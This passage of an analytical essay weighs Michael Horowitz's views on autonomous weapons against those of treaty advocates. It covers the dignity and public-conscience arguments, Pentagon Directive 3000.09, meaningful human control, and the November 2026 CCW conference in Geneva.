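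Horowitz thought that the dignity argument had "a moral force" but "may romanticize warfare". Everyone who joins the military knows they may die, he wrote, and it is unclear why being shot by a machine is worse than being bludgeoned or set on fire by a person. War has long been impersonal. The British army suffered nearly 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Somme, and American bombers burned Tokyo without choosing individual victims. Sparrow had argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that there is no real difference in this regard between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept.

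The historical examples do show that dignity can't justify banning only autonomous weapons, unless they differ from artillery in some relevant way. But they are strange examples to use in defence of a weapon, because many people think the firebombing of Tokyo was wrong. The point about accepting the risk doesn't apply to conscripts, and it certainly doesn't apply to a student near a gas station.

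Horowitz conceded more when he discussed particular weapons. He saw few new problems with munitions, or with guns that guard a fixed position. His example was a South Korean gun pointed at the demilitarised zone, where almost anyone it could aim at would be a lawful target. But he wrote that autonomous aircraft that fly thousands of miles and decide whom to attack could undermine human dignity in some scenarios, "even if they behave in ways that comply with the law of war". He was also more worried about using such platforms in cities than against ships or planes on a clear battlefield.

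This is a large concession, because it means that obeying the law may not be enough. Horowitz noticed that the smarter Harpy he imagined, which could recognise a hospital, would also take over a judgment that a person now makes. He left open how to weigh that loss of human judgment against the benefit of recognising the hospital. He appeared to have settled the matter by 2026, when he told Schneider that the ethical arguments were not very persuasive so long as a human remained accountable. Accountability answers Sparrow's objection but not Heyns's, because Heyns objects to how the decision is made as well as to what happens afterwards.

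### The public conscience

Campaigners also argue that public revulsion has legal weight. Under the Martens Clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch reasons that the clause applies to autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically addresses them. On a strong reading of the clause, a weapon that offends the public conscience is arguably already unlawful, while on a weaker reading the clause only helps lawyers interpret existing rules whose meaning is in doubt. Critics reply that the clause is a failsafe for gaps in the law, and that such gaps are rare.

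The clause has influenced a treaty before, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Campaigners and experts invoked it, and shared horror at the weapon helped bring about the ban even though they had not agreed that existing law prohibited such lasers.

Charli Carpenter surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in 2013 to find out whether the public felt a similar horror at autonomous weapons. She asked them how they felt about the weapons and to explain why in their own words. By Human Rights Watch's count, 68 percent of those with a view were opposed, 48 percent strongly. The opposed share of all respondents was smaller, since some were unsure. Carpenter (2013) found the highest opposition among active-duty troops, which she thought notable because some critics of the campaign wanted to leave such decisions to the military.

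In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how firm this opposition was. He asked one group of Americans a question similar to Carpenter's, with no further context. In this group, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and the rest were unsure. Excluding the unsure, about 56 percent were opposed, compared with Carpenter's 68 percent. Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the difference may not mean much.

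Other groups first read a scenario. Some learned that the weapons would protect US troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and some that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to treat public opposition as proof that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience. He went further in a later talk, saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are deploying the weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That doesn't quite follow, because someone can think a weapon is wrong and still want it if the enemy has it.

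Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour. If she had told people to imagine robots slaughtering civilians, she wrote, he would have been the first to complain. She also thought he had measured support for the weapons, whereas conscience concerns what people think is right. Some Americans will support torture if a survey asks them to imagine a ticking bomb, but they may still object to it morally. In her own survey, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons.

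Horowitz answered that he had not claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how far opinion would move. Carpenter had already found opposition, so favourable scenarios were the natural test. He expected unfavourable ones to increase opposition. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answers may not be settled views, and politicians and campaigners will influence what they come to think. He also noted that a neutral question has problems too, because someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones.

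In a longer version of the reply, Horowitz disputed Carpenter's distinction between moral and practical reasons. He argued that a person who supports a weapon because it would save lives may be making a moral judgment about consequences, and that nothing in the Martens Clause excludes such judgments. Carpenter still disagreed. She commented under his post that she did not object to survey experiments in general, but that his had asked people to "turn their consciences off" while they answered.

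Horowitz's design was a reasonable way to test whether opposition can weaken, but it can't show how opinion would settle in a real debate, where people would hear from both sides. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, came closer to what Carpenter had asked for by testing the objections themselves on 999 Americans. They found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons would make more mistakes than human-operated ones. They found limited evidence that concern about dignity drove opposition. This helps Horowitz, since opposition that rests on fear of errors could fade if the weapons improve, though it would grow if they performed badly.

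Carpenter agreed with Horowitz that surveys of Americans were not enough. A 2015 survey of 1,002 people from 54 countries found that 56 percent opposed autonomous weapons, and the most common main reason was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that in a December 2018 Ipsos poll in 26 countries, 61 percent opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for that poll, but its result is in line with the others.

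People in many countries tend to dislike autonomous weapons when first asked about them. Whether that amounts to a "dictate of public conscience" is a legal question that more polling probably won't settle. Horowitz wants a high bar for anyone who claims to speak for humanity, and he sees shifts in public opinion as a reason for caution. But if shifting opinion were enough to defeat an appeal to conscience, the Martens Clause would protect almost nobody, because people's views on torture shift too.

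## The rules Horowitz prefers, and how they compare with a treaty

Horowitz wants each government to decide weapon by weapon what is fit to use, and rival governments to agree on ways to stop accidents from turning into wars. His model for the national rules is Directive 3000.09, which his office rewrote in 2023.

### What the directive requires

The Pentagon must test every semi-autonomous or autonomous weapon it develops to show that the weapon works as intended and seldom fails. For some autonomous weapons, the directive also requires senior officials to conduct two reviews, one after research and prototyping but before formal development, and another before troops receive the weapon. Horowitz told CSIS in January 2024 that several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US officer, must approve the weapon both times.

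Horowitz said in 2025 that the reviewers use a simple checklist, based on rules that already existed, to decide whether a weapon does what it should and whether commanders can use it lawfully. A weapon that nobody could use within the laws of war would fail, as would an ordinary bomb with the same defect. Non-lethal weapons and weapons that protect bases and ships from attack, such as the Phalanx, are exempt from the extra reviews because, Horowitz says, the usual checks are enough for them. The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and it doesn't regulate research, prototypes or experiments.

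Horowitz has described the burden of the approval process differently to different audiences. At CSIS he called the double approval "a huge bureaucratic lift" and offered it as a sign of how seriously the department took safety. A year later he assured the armed services that the requirements were not an undue burden. Both descriptions can be true, because a short list of questions may still be hard to get past half a dozen powerful offices. In that case, the added safety comes from senior officials' attention rather than stricter criteria, and it depends heavily on who those officials are.

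### Human judgment in three imagined weapons

American officials often say that policy requires a "human in the loop", which many listeners take to mean that a person approves each attack. Horowitz's office deliberately left those words out of the directive. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Horowitz explains as an informed decision made before the use of force by a person who is accountable for it. He considers three weapons that don't exist yet.

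The easiest case is an air-to-air missile with AI-enabled targeting, fired where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, looks for a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers into it. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz says this is also true of existing radar-guided missiles, and that the only difference is a smarter seeker. This understates the change somewhat, because a pilot who fires a radar-guided AMRAAM has usually picked out an aircraft on radar, whereas the imagined missile may find one the operator never knew about.

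His second case builds on collaborative combat aircraft, drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside a crewed fighter, whose pilot oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a later version with orders to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. It would find the bombers and launch missiles at them by itself. Tests would first have to show that its software could identify the right aircraft. The commander would then exercise human judgment by deciding to send the drone on this mission, and would be accountable for what it does.

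An autonomous tank is much harder to build and test because it could meet many kinds of target in many settings. Horowitz expects it would need close human oversight and a narrow mission unless AI improved a great deal. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

So the amount of human involvement can range from a decision to launch one missile to an order that covers a whole mission, and the Pentagon decides which is appropriate after looking at the test results. This is sensible engineering, but it is a rather weak limit on what an army may do, because the army decides for itself what is appropriate. But the 2012 version of the directive, as Horowitz and Scharre summarised it, also called for limits on how long a weapon operates, clear procedures for switching it off, and protection against tampering.

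### Did he change his mind about "meaningful human control"?

In 2025 Horowitz defended the US government's long opposition to the phrase "meaningful human control". Ten years earlier, he and Scharre had written a primer on what the phrase should mean, but the primer is consistent with his later position.

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Horowitz and Scharre illustrated the idea with a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person's control is not meaningful, because they know nothing about the target. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, but has meaningful control because he or she understands the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful.

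Horowitz and Scharre rejected stricter definitions, including one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of these weapons. The committee had proposed that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders had lacked such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock after throwing it. They thought a definition that most ordinary weapons fail to meet does little to identify what is new in autonomous ones.

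They also did not recommend making the phrase law. They took no position on whether it was a new legal principle or just a way to make sure armies follow the existing ones. They left open which level of command should exercise control, and ended by asking whether it was "even the right concept". In a statement during the UN talks that April, CNAS (2015) also declined to say whether states should adopt the concept.

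In 2025 Horowitz reported nearly the same objection, that the phrase implies a level of supervision many existing guided weapons don't meet. In 2015 he had tried to define it so that those weapons could meet it, but by 2025 he preferred to drop the phrase. His underlying standard had changed little. Even the imagined bomber-hunting drone might satisfy the primer's three requirements, if the commander knew enough about where it would fly and what it would encounter there.

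His worries changed more. The primer warned that the desire for an advantage could push militaries to build weapons with less human control, and that one malfunctioning autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets. The 2025 article is mostly about the opposite danger, that officials will hold back useful weapons because they wrongly believe a ban or a "loop" requirement exists. The difference in audience explains some of this change, and by then the war in Ukraine had also shown how badly remotely piloted drones suffer from jamming.

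### Agreements between rivals

The Political Declaration extends some of the directive's ideas to other countries. States that endorse it commit to following the laws of war and testing their military AI properly, among other things. Fifty-one states, including the United States but not Russia or China, had endorsed it when Horowitz spoke at CSIS in January 2024. The number grew slowly, and by spring 2026 Horowitz put it at sixty.

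He has also proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other and arranged for their navies to discuss incidents regularly. The agreement he proposes would create a forum where governments share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. Horowitz suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents.

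Such a forum might help if a drone strayed or fired by mistake, because the other side would have someone to ask and some reason to believe it was an accident. It would not help in the first few seconds of a clash between two swarms, the period Altmann and Sauer fear most. Horowitz himself says confidence-building measures are "not a panacea".

Horowitz accepts a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. He finds the wording awkward but thinks it arguably makes sense for weapons this destructive, and as an official he invited all nuclear-armed states to make the same commitment. Britain and France had already done so, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater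 vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon. Horowitz doubts that most countries would build such systems, but calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

A person in the loop also has to be willing to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer with a more impressive system would simply believe it, a tendency usually called automation bias.

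He has the same worry about the AI tools that help senior commanders plan operations. Soldiers who use weapons have training, standard procedures and strong incentives to be careful. He told Schneider that these "don't necessarily apply to senior leaders", who may know little about AI and rely on it for much larger decisions. His 2026 article proposes calibration as the remedy, which means matching people's trust in a tool to how well it works.

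None of the rules he defends does much about this. The directive doesn't cover planning tools, and neither would a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Political Declaration covers military AI broadly, so it applies to them in principle, but a promise to test software won't make a general sceptical of it.

### What treaty supporters now ask for

Stop Killer Robots now backs a "two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", under which a treaty would outlaw some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026) told delegates in September that the prohibitions should cover weapons that target people, though it was willing to leave this for the negotiations. Others want to prohibit weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation asked early in 2026 for a prohibition on these weapons and on systems that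 don't allow meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, explains in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that people who use unpredictable weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

This is much closer to Horowitz's views than the ban he criticised in 2015. In his 2025 article he wrote that it is easier to imagine proving that an autonomous weapon can accurately hit enemy ships or planes than proving that one can accurately hit individual people. He thought it would be harder still to prove this for a weapon that judges for itself whether a person is a combatant. If the Pentagon's reviewers agree with him, they would reject many of the weapons that campaigners want to prohibit. They would also reject a weapon that behaved unpredictably, which he told CSIS "doesn't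 work".

Horowitz treats the targeting of people as a problem of testing, so a weapon could pass if the technology improved enough. A treaty would ban weapons that target people however well they performed, including some he finds unobjectionable, such as the South Korean gun that guards the demilitarised zone. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a weapon that attacks a crewed bomber is targeting people. If they decide it isn't, both the air-to-air missile and the combat drone he discusses could remain legal.

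The two camps' vocabulary has also converged. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) records that in December 2025 the UN expert group had provisional agreement on describing these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, which is close to the Pentagon's definition. A paper by the group's chair, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, combines the two camps' phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The compromise wording doesn't settle how much control is enough, and the group had agreed that no part of the text was final until all of it was. Still, the lack of a shared definition is a weaker reason for not negotiating than it was in 2021.

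### Voluntary rules and existing law

Before a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected were not enough, and asked for laws. The Political Declaration is also unenforceable. A state that breaks it violates no treaty, and a new government can stop following it. The directive binds people inside the Pentagon, but only while the Pentagon keeps it. Horowitz acknowledged in 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace it.

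Horowitz argues that the most important limits are already law. He told Schneider that Biden-era policy is not what is "standing between us and the kill bots". The directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate, treaty-based rules on the use of force apply when a commander uses one. The commander must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. These duties are the same for a bow and arrow as for an autonomous weapon.

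Schneider asked what use this was if a defence secretary told commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general remained to object. Horowitz replied that this would be a problem with whether the Pentagon follows the law, and a reason not to do business with it at all, but not an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. He had made a similar point in 2024, saying that if Russia used autonomous weapons, the United States would probably be concerned because of how Russia fights, not because the weapons were autonomous.

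Horowitz is right that autonomy doesn't create lawlessness, and a government that ignores the existing laws of war may well ignore a new treaty. His reply is weaker for governments that try to obey the law. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search alone, how large an area it may cover or whether it may select people as targets. Two law-abiding armies could adopt very different rules on these points. A treaty could set common rules, and if he is right about what the law already requires, careful armies would lose little by accepting them.

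### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members meet every few years to review the convention. The 2021 conference failed to agree on any steps towards new law, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states that included the United States and Russia. In August 2026, before the next conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. The group's chair told a meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2026) that the group had adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as "significantly watered down".

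Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the November conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They aimed for a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. Around 100 countries favoured binding rules. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

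*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that was unhappy with the result, and parts of his account rely on what delegates said in the corridors. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some states wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Others wanted the text to say mainly that a new instrument would clarify existing law.

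Overnight on Friday, the majority gave up several phrases to win the support of Russia and the United States. They replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

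The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. The agreement left open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

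The outcome supports Horowitz's argument in that it is good evidence that a binding treaty with all the leading military powers is out of reach for now. It also fits the warning he and Kahn gave in February that the UN effort was losing touch with what armies were doing. It is weaker evidence for the reasons he usually gives, which are the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon and of checking compliance. In Løvold's account, the last obstacles were instead the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Governments may have had definitions and compliance in mind without saying so, but it seems at least as likely that they just wanted to avoid limits on what they could do.

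Because the CCW requires consensus, its outcome also understates the support for binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted. Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. If all 100 or so countries joined, the treaty would have more members than the Political Declaration and would place firmer duties on them. The United States, which endorsed the declaration, would probably not join. Russia had not endorsed the declaration when Horowitz discussed it at CSIS, and in Geneva it resisted even the word "negotiate", so it may well stay outside both.
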